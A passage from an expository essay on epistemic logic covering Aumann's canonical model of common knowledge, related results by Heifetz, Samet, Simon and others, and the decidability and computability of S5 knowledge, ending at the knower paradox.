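4. Some state ω′ contains this whole infinite list. It is in i's cell at ω, and none of the formulas f1, f2, ... is true there. So i's cell is not inside the union, and i does not know the union after all.

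Aumann credits the logician Moshe Vardi with an example that makes this result look strange. In it, a third person, Carol, knows that x is not common knowledge between Ann and Bob, but doesn't know at which level it fails. Let m0 be x, let m1 be "Ann and Bob both know m0", let m2 be "Ann and Bob both know m1", and so on. The event that x is not common knowledge between them is the union of the events for "not m0", "not m1", "not m2", and so on. By the truth axiom, each m implies the one before it, so a finite disjunction of these negations is equivalent to its last member. By 10.1, Carol can then know in the canonical model that x is not common knowledge only if she knows, for some particular n, that mn is false, so Vardi's case cannot arise there.

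In an ordinary partition model, Carol can know that a fact is not common knowledge between Ann and Bob, yet consider every finite level of mutual knowledge of it possible. Suppose only Ann sees a coin, and if it shows heads, her computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, but any message can get lost, and then the exchange stops. Let s0 be the state in which the coin shows tails and no messages are sent. For n ≥ 1, let sn be the state in which the coin shows heads and the computers send n messages, the last of which gets lost. Ann cannot tell whether her latest message or the reply to it was lost, so her cells are {s0}, {s1, s2}, {s3, s4} and so on. Bob's are {s0, s1}, {s2, s3} and so on. Let x stand for heads, let m0 be x, and let each later mn say that Ann and Bob both know the previous formula in the sequence. Then mn is true from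 state sn+1 onwards but false at sn, so x is not common knowledge at any state. Carol knows how the system works but nothing about the coin or the messages, so her only cell contains all the states. She therefore knows that x is not common knowledge, but for each n she considers it possible that mn is true.

We can find Carol's cell in the canonical model by replacing each state with the list of formulas true at it. Her list contains "not k_Carol not mn" for every n. By the same reasoning as in the proof of 10.1, her cell contains a state at which every mn is true, as though the messages had gone back and forth forever. At that state, x is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. So Carol no longer knows that x is not common knowledge between them, although the same formulas are true as before.

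We can treat this as a defect of the canonical model. Carol's knowledge seems ordinary, since she has understood how the computers work, yet the model gives her a possibility that she has already excluded. Alternatively, we can accept the result and say that Carol has no knowledge beyond what finite sentences can express, and that no set of such sentences she knows excludes the endless exchange. Aumann does not choose between the two readings. Both models make the same formulas true, so we would need other grounds to decide whether the endless exchange is a real possibility or a by-product of using finite sentences.

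Adding a symbol for common knowledge would let Carol say what she knows, but Aumann's way of building states would no longer work, because a list of formulas could be free of finitely derivable contradictions and still have no model. One such list is the infinite list "x is not common knowledge between Ann and Bob", m0, m1, m2, .... Every finite part of it is true at some state of the message model, but the whole list cannot be true at any state. There would also still be only countably many formulas, so most events would still lack one.

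### Common knowledge of formulas and of sets

For a single person, two states in the canonical model are in the same cell exactly when the person knows the same formulas at both. Simon (1999), in *The difference between common knowledge of formulas and sets*, proves that this equivalence does not extend to common knowledge.

The smallest event that contains a given state and is self-evident to everyone consists of the states reachable from it by a series of moves, each within somebody's cell. We can call this event a component (Simon calls it a "cell", but that word already has another use here). The formulas that are common knowledge at a state are those true throughout its component, so each component has a single set of such formulas. Simon asked how many components can share the same set and found that, if there are countably many formulas, the answer is always either one or uncountably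 many.

The two coin states are an example of the first case. Wherever it is common knowledge that Ann knows whether x and Bob doesn't, the component consists of just these two states. At the other extreme are components where only the tautologies are common knowledge. With two or more people, there are uncountably many of these.

To construct one of them, Simon goes through the consistent formulas and chooses for each a finite model with a state where it is true. He then links these models in a chain, joining a cell of Ann's in the first model to one of hers in the second, then a cell of Bob's in the second to one of his in the third, and so on. Whether a formula of depth d is true at a state depends only on the states within d moves of it, so each formula remains true at its chosen state as long as the links are farther away than that. Every consistent formula is then true somewhere in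 the chain, so only the tautologies are true everywhere.

There are uncountably many such components. Suppose one of them contained every state at which some consistent formula f is true. Since f is also true in some finite model, the component would have to be finite, but no finite set of states can make every consistent formula true somewhere, as these components do. So for each d, the states within d moves of a given starting point form a thin set, one that does not contain the whole event of any consistent formula. The Baire category theorem, a standard result of topology, implies that countably many thin sets cannot cover the canonical model. For each formula that is not a tautology, the states where it is common knowledge also form a thin set. Countably many components would add only countably many more thin sets, so they could not cover the remaining states, where only tautologies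 are common knowledge.

This makes it hard to explain a game to its players before they receive their private information. The explanation should tell them which component they are in and nothing more. A list of everything that is common knowledge may be consistent with uncountably many components. One could instead describe a single state from the component, but this specifies a complete situation that might arise in the game, and choosing such a state for every component requires the axiom of choice. Simon suspected that some would regard it as cheating.

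In *Locally finite knowledge structures*, Simon (2011) considers the case in which everything commonly known follows from the common knowledge of finitely many formulas. These formulas either determine a single finite component or are compatible with uncountably many components in which every cell is finite and uncountably many others with infinitely many uncountable cells. The difference matters for games with finitely many actions, because finite cells guarantee an equilibrium at each state, though the strategies may be too irregular to have an average payoff over the whole model. So the commonly known sentences may not determine whether a game has this guarantee.

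### An S5 operator without a partition

If most events have no formula, a modeler might leave them out. The remaining events need only form an algebra, a collection that contains the set of all states, the complement of each of its events, and the union of any two. The operator K then applies only to events in the algebra. Samet (2010), in *S5 knowledge without partitions*, shows that such an operator can satisfy all the S5 axioms even though no partition generates it. Aumann derived a partition using single-state events and infinite unions, which an algebra need not contain.

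Samet also gives an exact condition for a partition to exist. At any state, the only reasonable candidate for the person's cell is the intersection of all the events of the form K(E) that obtain there. The condition is that any event A that overlaps each of these events also overlaps their intersection. In other words, if everything the person knows taken together rules out A, then some single thing they know rules it out. The condition always holds if the algebra is finite or contains every set of states.

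It fails in the following example. The states are the integers. The person knows the remainder that the true number leaves on division by each positive integer, but has no other source of information. The remainder events are the events that these remainders can settle, namely the empty set and the finite unions of two-way infinite arithmetic sequences, such as the odd numbers or {..., −13, −3, 7, 17, ...}. P is the set of positive integers, and the algebra contains everything that we can build from P and the remainder events with "not" and "or". K(E) is the largest remainder event inside E.

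We have to check that every event E in the algebra contains a largest remainder event. E consists of the positive members of some remainder event F and the non-positive members of another one, G. Suppose H is a remainder event inside E. Any members of H outside G must be positive, but they also form a remainder event, and a nonempty remainder event always includes negative numbers. So H has no members outside G, and by the same reasoning it has none outside F. The largest remainder event inside E is therefore the intersection of F and G. The S5 axioms follow. K(E) lies inside E by definition, and the complement of a remainder event is again a remainder event, so a person who does not know E knows that they do not know it.

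Suppose the true number is 7. The person knows that it is odd, that it leaves remainder 7 when divided by 10 or by 100, and so on. No other integer fits all of this, so the cell would have to be {7}, and the person would know that the number is positive. But P contains no nonempty remainder event, so K(P) is empty, and the person never knows that the number is positive. Any finite number of remainders is compatible with some negative number, and under K the person knows only what follows from finitely many remainders. In Samet's other example, which works the same way, the person knows every digit of an infinite string of 0s and 1s but does not know whether the string eventually consists only of 0s.

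We can always restore a partition by changing the set of states. Samet proves that every S5 operator on an algebra has a counterpart that comes from a partition and has the same relations between events. For the integers, the counterpart needs an extra state that leaves all the same remainders as 7 but is not positive, much as Carol's cell in the canonical model gained a state in which the messages never stop. The truth of a formula depends only on the relations between events, so no formula can distinguish the two versions. Samet concludes that every logic, including S5, that is valid in all the structures with partitions is also valid in some without them.

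## Whether the players know one another's partitions (1976–1999)

We used Ann's partition to work out that Bob knows that Ann knows how the coin fell, and it seems that Bob would have to use it too. If he had no idea how Ann's information depends on the state, he could know a great deal about the coin without knowing anything about what Ann knows. If so, K_Bob(K_Ann(E)) would presuppose that Bob knows Ann's partition, and common knowledge of E would presuppose common knowledge of the partitions. Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul accept this in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* (1997) and hold that the definition of common knowledge itself requires a commonly known model.

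In Moscati's example, a variable v takes a value from 1 to 6, with one state for each value. Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Bob knows that v is at most 4 in states 1, 2 and 3. Suppose v is 1. Ann's cell {1, 2} lies inside {1, 2, 3}, so in the model she knows that Bob knows that v is at most 4. But from her own information she knows only that v is 1 or 2. To conclude anything about Bob's knowledge, she apparently also needs to know that he can rule out 5 and 6 in both cases.

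Moscati replies that Ann needs nothing further, because "v is at most 3" and "Bob knows that v is at most 4" are the same event, {1, 2, 3}, and K_Ann gives the same result for both descriptions. This is correct about the operator, but it doesn't explain why we may read K_Ann(K_Bob(E)) as "Ann knows that Bob knows E". Moscati agrees that actual knowledge does not work like the operator.

### Aumann's replies

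In 1976 Aumann argued that we lose no generality by assuming the partitions are common knowledge. A full description of a state includes how each person gets their information, so it fixes each person's cell. If Ann is unsure which of two partitions Bob has, then some state was not fully described, and we should replace it with two states that Ann cannot tell apart, one for each possibility, as we did for Bob's secret peek. If any doubts about partitions remain, we split again.

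In his 1989 notes, Aumann raises the worry that we might need a second model to describe what people know about the first, then a third, and so on, "without end even in the transfinite domain". Moscati objects that even two people and one letter require a continuum of states. Size alone seems a weak objection, since economists routinely use the real line. The problem would be more serious if no set of states were large enough.

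Liu (2019), in *Two Tales of Epistemic Models*, doubts that finite beings could grasp such all-inclusive states, and shows that knowing even one's own information structure can add to what one knows. If Dr. Watson knew his own possibility sets, for example, he could infer from his uncertainty about the dog that it was silent, as Holmes would, and so gain knowledge that he lacks in the model. People with partitions gain nothing from such reflection, because their possibility set is the same at every state in a cell.

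Aumann's second reply, in 1987, compares the partitions to a dictionary. Ann may not know which cell Bob is in, and finding out would teach her something about him. His partition only lists the information he would have in each state. On this view, common knowledge of the partitions follows from what we mean by a state, so we don't have to assume it. Yet in another work from that year, quoted in Fukuda's *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (2024), Aumann wrote that "the model itself must be assumed common knowledge".

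A dictionary whose entries are bare labels such as h and t is not much use, so Aumann's third reply, in the notes of 1989 and the paper of 1999, relies on the canonical model, whose states are lists of formulas. In this model the partitions come from the operators k_i, so whether Bob knows Ann's partition depends on whether he knows k_Ann, the operator that turns a formula f into the formula k_Ann f. If f stands for "it will snow tomorrow", Bob only has to understand that k_Ann f stands for "Ann knows that it will snow tomorrow". He doesn't have to know whether she does. Without this understanding he could not consider such formulas. Aumann concludes that everyone "knows" the operators, and therefore the partitions.

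The quotation marks are Aumann's own, and he warns in a footnote that this "knowing" differs in meaning from the knowledge that k_i represents. A formula in the system can express that Bob knows f, but not that he "knows" an operator or a partition.

Moscati objects that such knowledge would be of little use in a game. If Ann knows that Bob knows it will snow, she may be able to rule out some of his actions, but she cannot rule out any just by understanding the words "Bob knows". That is true, but Aumann is describing what Ann must understand before the formula k_Ann k_Bob f makes sense to her. He does not take the formula itself to mean only that she understands those words.

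Fukuda proposes a test that can be applied inside a model. The players are commonly certain of the model if, whenever someone knows an event, it is common knowledge that they know it. The coin model fails because Ann knows that the coin shows heads and Bob does not know that she knows. A partition model passes only if everyone has the same partition. The test therefore checks whether people know which cell the others are in, which is more than Aumann claimed. Fukuda also shows that one standard result of game theory doesn't require this certainty. If players reason logically and commonly believe that everyone is rational, their actions survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions, even if each player is certain only of their own strategy and of how their own beliefs depend on the state.

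### Splitting a cell without changing a formula

In *How canonical is the canonical model?*, Heifetz agrees that anyone who understands the language "knows" the operators, but argues that this does not mean they also "know" the partitions, because the lists of formulas do not determine the partitions.

A partition of the canonical states *fits* Ann if, for every formula f, she knows the event E_f at exactly the states whose lists contain k_Ann f. Aumann's partition is the coarsest one that fits. In any fitting partition, Ann knows the same events throughout a cell, so all the lists in that cell contain the same formulas beginning with k_Ann. Aumann's cells group all the states that agree on these formulas, so every cell of a fitting partition lies inside one of his.

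Splitting a cell never makes Ann lose knowledge, since an event that contains the whole cell also contains each part. But she might come to know more formulas. To prevent this, every formula that was false somewhere in the old cell must be false somewhere in each part.

A split with this property exists in the model where each state consists of a truth value for x and a string of binary digits for each person.

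1. Suppose all of Ann's digits are 0. She knows neither whether x is true nor any of Bob's digits, so her cell contains every string for Bob, combined with either truth value of x.
2. Split this cell by a tail event, one that no finite number of digits settles. Put the states in which Bob's digits are eventually constant in one part and all the others in the other.
3. Take any formula f that Ann did not know, and let n be its depth. It is false at some state in the old cell, and its truth there depends only on x and the first n digits of each string.
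4. Replace Bob's later digits with 0, 0, 0, .... The formula is still false, and the new state is in the eventually constant part. Replace them with 0, 1, 0, 1, ... instead, and we get a state in the other part where f is false. So Ann does not know f in either part.
5. The event for k_Ann f is therefore the same set as before. Since Bob's partition has not changed, the event for k_Bob k_Ann f is also the same, and so on for longer formulas.

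No formula has changed its truth value at any state, but Ann now always knows whether Bob's digits are eventually constant, which she did not before.

The same method works whenever Ann's string contains infinitely many zeros. We split her cell by whether the digits of Bob's string that she cannot observe are eventually constant. There is a continuum of such strings for Ann, each with its own cell, and we can choose separately whether to split each cell. We can do the same for Bob. This gives as many fitting pairs of partitions as there are subsets of the continuum, the largest number possible for a model of this size.

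So Bob could understand "Ann knows" perfectly and still be unable to tell from the lists whether Ann's cell is split. If we assume that one particular pair of partitions is common knowledge, we add what Heifetz calls an "informal but meaningful meta-assumption".

A defender of Aumann can say that we should choose the coarsest partition because K_i(E) should mean that E follows logically from the syntactic events that person i knows. Aumann (1999) gives this reason in *Interactive epistemology II*, a companion paper about probability. Whether Bob's digits are eventually constant does not follow from any collection of formulas that Ann knows, so on this reading of K_i(E) she cannot know it. But this reading assumes that Ann knows only what follows from the formulas she knows. Carol, who understood how the computers exchanged their messages, seemed to know something that did not follow from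 any finite sentences she knew.

The objection does not apply to finite cells. If we split Bob's cell {h, t} in the coin model, he learns how the coin fell, and k_Bob h becomes true at h. If we split any finite cell of the canonical model, some formula is true throughout one part and false throughout the other, so the person would learn whether it is true.

### Levels of knowledge beyond the finite ones

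One could try to repair the canonical model by adding information to each state. A knowledge hierarchy does this level by level, starting with the facts, such as how the coin fell. The first level specifies which facts each person considers possible, and every later level specifies which combinations of facts and lower-level descriptions they consider possible. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Hierarchies of knowledge*, require that people consider the actual lower-level description possible, that they be certain of their own lower levels, and that each level agree with the ones below it.

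The finite levels of Ann's hierarchy specify only which finite beginnings of Bob's string she considers possible. In the example above, she considers every finite beginning possible, and she still would if she considered only the eventually constant strings possible, or only the other strings. We therefore need another level, after all the finite ones, to distinguish these cases. In 1991, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi gave the first example of a model that needs such a level, using three people.

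Mathematicians use ordinals to number levels beyond the finite ones. The first infinite ordinal comes after 0, 1, 2, ..., and further ordinals follow it. Some ordinals, including the first infinite one, have no immediate predecessor and are called limits. The rank of a model is the first ordinal at which a further level would separate no more states. Every model has a rank because there are eventually no more states to separate.

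Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, construct a model of every rank, with only two people and one coin. Each person has a record with an entry at every level below the chosen ordinal, either S for "sober" or D for "drunk". These work much like the binary digits:

- S at level 0 means that the person knows how the coin fell.
- S at a level with an immediate predecessor means that they know the other person's previous entry.
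- Before each limit, both people always give in to drink, so that from some point on their entries are all D.
- S at a limit means that they know whether the other person's final run of D's before it began at an even or an odd level.

Ann can't tell from her earlier entries whether Bob's run began at an even or an odd level. She is drunk from some point on, and he may have stayed sober longer and then become drunk at either kind of level. So there is something new to know at every limit, and the following levels describe who knows whether the other knows it.

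It follows that there is no universal knowledge model, one into which every other model can be mapped without changing the facts or what people know. Such a map can lead only to a model of equal or higher rank, so a universal model would need a rank at least as high as every ordinal, and no model has one. Aumann's 1976 reply therefore works only for one situation at a time. We can keep splitting states until they fully describe a given situation, but no single set of states suffices for all situations.

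The 1999 paper shows that every model without duplicate states still fits into a hierarchy that stops at the first limit ordinal above the model's rank. In that hierarchy, the description of each of the model's states determines every player's cell. But the hierarchy contains other states whose descriptions do not determine the next level. The levels can also run through all the ordinals, though the result is too large to be a set.

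Another repair is to allow infinitely long formulas. We can then express the tail event as "Bob's digits are constant from the first on, or from the second on, or ...", where each alternative is itself an infinite combination of formulas. Heifetz reports that this is essentially equivalent to adding infinite levels. It has the same drawback, since we cannot limit in advance how complex the formulas must be.

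Many models need none of this. In one example from the 1999 paper, two generals planning an attack send confirmations back and forth by messenger, much as Ann's and Bob's computers did. The model has infinitely many states, but each cell contains at most two, and the finite levels determine all the cells.

Roy and Pacuit suggest redefining universality relative to a language of finite sentences, in which case universal knowledge models do exist. That may be enough for an analyst who cares only about what finite sentences can express, but it does not help anyone who thinks Ann might know things that such sentences cannot express.

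### Why probabilities leave less open

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that this difficulty does not arise with probabilistic beliefs. In their hierarchy, the first level gives each person's probabilities for the facts, and each later level gives that person's probabilities for combinations of facts and other people's lower-level beliefs. The finite levels determine all higher levels, and there is a universal model.

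This result depends on countable additivity, which requires the probability of a countable union of disjoint events to be the sum of their probabilities. Suppose Ann regards Bob's digits as independent tosses of a fair coin. The probability that m successive digits are all equal is 2/2^m, which approaches 0 as m grows. So for each starting point, the probability that all digits from there on are equal is 0. The event that Bob's digits are eventually constant is the union of these countably many events, so it also has probability 0. Ann's probabilities for finite beginnings therefore determine her probability for this tail event, even though her knowledge about finite beginnings did not determine whether she knew that the event had occurred.

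Mertens and Zamir also made topological assumptions about the set of possible facts. Heifetz and Samet (1996), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, proved that a universal model exists without these assumptions. But then a coherent sequence of finite-level beliefs does not always correspond to a possible person.

Aumann's companion paper adds probabilities to the lists of formulas. For each rational number a from 0 to 1, it has a formula meaning "person i's probability for f is at least a". Person i's probability for the event E_f at a state is the least upper bound of the numbers a for which the list contains this formula. Aumann proves that these probabilities extend in exactly one way to a countably additive measure on all events built from syntactic events by complements and countable unions, which include the tail events.

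With probabilities included, we can no longer split a cell as Heifetz did. Aumann requires every cell to be an event with a probability, and people to assign probability 1 to whatever they know. Ann's probabilities are the same throughout any one of her cells, because the lists there contain the same formulas about what she knows, and she knows her own probabilities. If we split the cell, then at each state she would have to assign probability 1 to the new cell containing that state. The same probabilities would therefore have to give every new cell probability 1, which is impossible because the new cells don't overlap.

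Ann can still assign probability 1 to something without knowing it. In the coin-toss example, she assigns probability 1 to the event that Bob's digits are not eventually constant, but her cell may contain states in which they are.

Aumann found no satisfactory syntactic definition of consistency like the deductive one he had used for knowledge, so he counts a list of formulas as consistent if it has a model. Under this definition, a formula can follow from infinitely many others without following from any finite number of them. For example, "Ann's probability for x is at least 1/2" follows from all the formulas "Ann's probability for x is at least r" with r less than 1/2, but not from finitely many of these. Aumann knew of no application in economics or game theory that needed such an infinite deduction.

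## What can be listed and decided in these models

Aumann's proofs use infinite lists freely. Each state is an infinite list, and building one means checking infinitely many times whether the list is still consistent. The proofs don't show whether an algorithm, here meaning a computer program with unlimited time and memory, could do any of this. The answer differs for formulas, states and what people know.

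A set is decidable if an algorithm can determine, for every item, whether it belongs to the set. The set of prime numbers is decidable because we can test any number above 1 by dividing it by every smaller number greater than 1. A set is recursively enumerable if an algorithm can list its members, though it may never confirm that an item is absent. One example is the set of programs that eventually halt when given their own text as input. An algorithm can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, and writing down each program when it halts. A program that has not yet been listed may still halt later.

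Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm decides this set. If one did, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts on its own text. D would then run forever if the program halts, and halt if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

If algorithms can list both the members and the non-members of a set, we can decide whether an item is in the set by running both lists until it appears on one of them. The programs that halt can be listed but not decided, so no algorithm can list the programs that never halt. There are countably many programs that never halt, so "countable" is a weaker condition than "recursively enumerable". The members of a countable set can be arranged in a sequence, but there may be no algorithm that produces one.

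### Formulas and tautologies

Aumann assumes for convenience that the language has at most countably many letters, and says that the assumption can be avoided. The assumption also makes the set of formulas decidable, though it isn't about algorithms. If the letters are named x1, x2, x3 and so on, every formula is a string over a finite set of symbols, and a program can check whether a string is a properly formed formula. With uncountably many letters, it makes no sense to ask whether the set of formulas is decidable, because there are not enough finite strings to name all the letters.

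The tautologies of S5_n are recursively enumerable because a program can check whether a sequence of formulas is a correct derivation. It can therefore go through all finite sequences of formulas and print the last formula of each derivation. This doesn't yet give us a way to recognize a formula that will never be printed.

Completeness guarantees that every formula that is not a tautology is false at some state of some partition model. That model might be infinite, in which case we could not search for it, but we can always shrink it to a finite one. Suppose f is false at a state of some model. The subformulas of f are f itself and all the formulas from which it is built.

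1. Put two states in the same group if the same subformulas of f are true at both. If f has m subformulas, there are at most 2^m groups.
2. Make the groups the states of a new model. Each letter in f is true at a group if it was true at the group's members.
3. Put two groups in the same cell for person i if the same subformulas beginning with k_i were true at their members.
4. Working up from the letters, we can check that every subformula has the same truth value at a group as it had at the group's members. The only case that takes any thought is k_i g. If k_i g was true at the members of a group, it was true at the members of every group in the new cell, and by the truth axiom so was g. If k_i g was false at some state, then g was false at another state in the same old cell (or at that state itself). States in an old cell agree on everything that i knows, so the group where g is false lies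 in the same new cell.

So f is false somewhere in a model with at most 2^m states.

The model in which Ann's and Bob's computers confirm each other's messages shows how this works. Its infinitely many states are s0, where the coin shows tails, and sn for each n ≥ 1, where it shows heads and the nth message gets lost. Let x stand for heads and let f be "if k_Bob x, then k_Ann k_Bob x". This is false at s2, where Bob has received Ann's message but his confirmation went missing. The states form four groups:

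| Group | Members | x | k_Bob x | k_Ann k_Bob x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s0 | false | false | false |
| B | s1 | true | false | false |
| C | s2 | true | true | false |
| D | s3, s4, s5, ... | true | true | true |

Ann's new cells are {A, B, C} and {D}, and Bob's are {A, B} and {C, D}. The formula f is false at C, as it should be. At A, Ann no longer knows that the coin shows tails, but "k_Ann not x" is not a subformula of f, so this does not affect f.

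We can now decide whether a formula f is a tautology. If f has m subformulas, we list every partition model with at most 2^m states for the people and letters in f, and evaluate f at every state of each model. The formula is a tautology exactly when it is never false.

This procedure is impractical. The formula above has five subformulas once we write "if" in terms of "not" and "or", so the bound is 32 states. With 32 numbered states, one letter and two people, there are more than 10^61 models to check.

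### How hard the decision is

There are better methods, and Halpern and Moses (1992), in *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, determined how much better they can get. They studied satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true at some state of some model. A method for deciding satisfiability also decides whether a formula is a tautology, because f is a tautology exactly when "not f" is not satisfiable.

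| Language | Satisfiability is complete for |
|---|---|
| One person | NP |
| Several people | PSPACE |
| Several people, with a symbol for common knowledge | exponential time |

NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it.

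For one person, satisfiability is NP-complete, just as it is in ordinary propositional logic, because every satisfiable formula has a small model. If f is true at a state s, we can discard every cell except the one that contains s. Within that cell, we need to keep only s and, for each subformula k g that is false at s, one state where g is false. Every subformula of f keeps its truth value at the remaining states, and there are no more of these states than symbols in f. A satisfiable formula of 100 symbols therefore has a model of at most 100 states, whereas the general method allowed for 2^100.

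With two people we can't discard the other cells. What Ann knows about Bob depends on Bob's cells at each state she considers possible, and what he knows about her at those states depends on further cells of hers. A fairly short formula can require a tree of states that doubles in size at each level. An algorithm can explore the tree one branch at a time and reuse its memory, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

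Halpern and Moses also consider distributed knowledge, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Adding it does not change the complexity, but adding common knowledge does, and no algorithm can then decide every formula in polynomial time. The tautologies are still decidable, even though Aumann's way of constructing states fails in the language with common knowledge. Only infinite lists of formulas cause that failure, and a decision procedure deals with a single formula.

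A question can be decidable in this sense and still be far too hard for a person to answer. *Belief and Incompleteness* describes two computer agents about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules. The second says it does, and the first replies that it must then know whether White has a forced win from the start. The second agrees, and they decide that there is no reason to play. Whether White has a forced win is decidable because chess has finitely many positions, but no foreseeable computer could search the whole game tree. Under the S5 assumptions, an agent who knows the rules in enough detail still knows the answer.

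### States

With two people there is a continuum of states, so no sequence, computable or not, contains them all. An algorithm also could not take an arbitrary state as input, because the input would be infinitely long.

A state is a set of formulas, so we can still ask whether an individual state is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is in it. If an algorithm can list a state's formulas, the state is decidable. To decide whether f is in the state, we run the listing until f or "not f" appears. One of them must appear because the state is complete.

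Every algorithm has a finite text, so there are only countably many algorithms and hence only countably many decidable states. The rest, which are most of the states, are undecidable. One example comes from the model whose states are made of binary digits. Every string of digits is allowed in this model, so if all programs are numbered, there is a state in which Ann's nth digit is 1 if program n halts on its own text and 0 if it does not. The list for this state contains "Ann knows whether Bob knows whether ... x", with n operators, exactly when program n halts on its own text. An algorithm that decided this list would therefore decide which programs halt on their own text, which no algorithm can do.

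Aumann's construction can also produce decidable states. If we start it from a single consistent formula, the list is finite at every stage, and we can check its consistency by deciding whether a certain formula is a tautology. The construction is then an algorithm, though a slow one. To find out whether g is in the resulting state, we run it until it reaches g. Every consistent formula is therefore true at some decidable state, even though most of the states where it is true may be undecidable.

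### Knowledge that can be listed can be decided

The formulas that Ann knows at a state are those f for which k_Ann f is on the state's list. Under S5, if an algorithm can list these formulas, then an algorithm can also decide whether a given formula is among them. Many people would expect only listing to be possible for someone who learns things by proving them.

1. If Ann does not know f, then by negative introspection she knows "not k_Ann f".
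2. If she knows "not k_Ann f", then by truth it is the case, so she does not know f.
3. So for every formula f, Ann knows exactly one of f and "not k_Ann f".
4. Suppose an algorithm lists everything she knows. To find out whether she knows f, run it until either f or "not k_Ann f" appears. One of them must, and it settles the question.

The same algorithm also lists what she doesn't know, if we print f whenever "not k_Ann f" appears. The argument uses only truth and negative introspection. It doesn't assume that Ann runs the algorithm herself or is good at logic.

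The theorem implies only that Ann's knowledge is decidable if an algorithm can list it. At the state whose digits record which programs halt, Ann knows all her own digits, so her knowledge is undecidable and no algorithm can list it.

Provable sentences do have the intermediate status that S5 rules out for knowledge. A program can list everything that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic by searching through proofs, but no program can decide whether a given sentence follows from them. If a program halts, we can prove in arithmetic that it does by writing out its computation step by step. If it doesn't halt, there is no proof that it does, assuming that the axioms are true. So if we could decide which sentences are provable, we could also decide which programs halt, and that is impossible.

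Suppose Ann's language has one letter for each sentence of arithmetic, and a proof search yields exactly what she knows about arithmetic and about her own knowledge. Her knowledge would then be recursively enumerable and, by the theorem, decidable. We could use it to decide which arithmetical sentences are provable, which is impossible. So no S5 knower can know exactly what such a proof search yields.

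An S5 knower can know exactly the provable sentences of arithmetic. Suppose Ann's partition has a single cell, with one state for each combination of truth values that the sentences of arithmetic can take in a structure where the axioms hold. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence is true in all these structures exactly when it is provable, so those are the sentences she knows. This is an ordinary partition model, so it satisfies every S5 axiom. But Ann also knows, for each unprovable sentence, that she doesn't know it, and no search could list all the unprovable sentences. This is not a problem if knowledge means whatever follows from a person's signal, but if it means what the person could work out, Ann knows too much about her own ignorance.

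### Knowledge as provability and as computation

Game theorists had reason to care about this around 1990 because they were beginning to model players as machines. In *Algorithmic Knowledge and Game Theory*, Binmore and Shin (1992) examine what players know about the results of one another's reasoning. Game theory has long had models of players who don't know their opponents' poker hands or preferences, but it has usually taken for granted that rational players can replicate each other's reasoning. Binmore and Shin point out that the formal definitions of common knowledge, starting with Aumann's, need a state space to exist beforehand, which makes them an awkward starting point for an account of how players reason.

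If players are algorithms, "Ann knows f" might mean that her algorithm eventually prints f. The set of formulas she knows is then recursively enumerable by definition, and if it is not also decidable, truth or negative introspection must fail. The standard example is an algorithm that searches for proofs in a consistent theory T of arithmetic. T can describe its own proofs, so it has sentences that mean "T proves f". If we read these as "Ann knows f", the S5 principles hold or fail as follows.

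- Distribution, positive introspection and necessitation survive. For example, when T proves f, one can verify the proof inside T, so T also proves that it proves f.
- Negative introspection fails whenever it is needed. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in T that even one sentence is unprovable would amount to a proof that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T has no such proof. On this reading, Ann never knows of any sentence that she doesn't know it.
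- The truth axiom is no longer a tautology. Everything T proves may in fact be true, but by Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves f, then f" only for those f that it proves anyway. So Ann doesn't know in general that what she knows is true.

This is very different from S5. Few people would call a player sensible if she could never recognize that she doesn't know something.

Shin (1993), in *Logical Structure of Common Knowledge*, also treats knowledge as provability. Far fewer of the S5 assumptions fail if the proofs start from a person's evidence instead of the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose Dr. Watson's evidence contains the bark if the dog barked and is otherwise empty, and he knows whatever follows from that evidence and the general fact that he notices barks. As in the two-state model, only negative introspection fails. When the dog is silent, the fact that his evidence is empty is not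 one of his premises, so he cannot prove that he has no proof of a bark. Undecidability plays no part, because there is only one letter and two states.

One can also require the machine to answer, for every sentence, whether it believes it. *On Computable Beliefs of Rational Machines* (Megiddo 1989) is about computable beliefs. If "computable" means decidable, our theorem does not count against negative introspection, but deduction becomes a problem. Suppose a machine's beliefs are decidable, consistent and closed under logical deduction, and include the basic facts of arithmetic. We can then write a program that checks whether the machine believes "this program prints 0", and prints 1 if so and 0 if not. (The program can refer to itself because a program can reconstruct its own text.) If the machine believes the sentence, the program prints 1, and the machine can deduce this from basic arithmetic,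 so its beliefs are inconsistent. If the machine does not believe it, the program prints 0, and the machine can deduce that, so it does believe the sentence, which is a contradiction. A consistent machine with decidable beliefs that include basic arithmetic must therefore miss some logical consequences of what it believes, so it violates distribution or the part of necessitation that makes it believe every logical truth.

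In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) studies two players who choose by computable algorithms that are common knowledge between them. The players can act rationally if we consider only a natural subset of solvable games and opponents whose algorithms are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. I therefore would not read anything above as showing that computable players cannot be rational. Canning's result is about choice, not the axioms of knowledge, but it suggests that limiting the questions a player has to answer may be more useful than weakening the player's logic.

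### The knower paradox

The sentence "Ann does not know this sentence" leads to a contradiction however Ann arrives at her knowledge. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a formal version, the paradox of the knower, in 1960. It arises when knowledge is a predicate of sentences in a language that contains arithmetic. Each formula has a code number, and Know(n) means that Ann knows the sentence with number n. We can then use arithmetic to construct the sentence without a word like "this".

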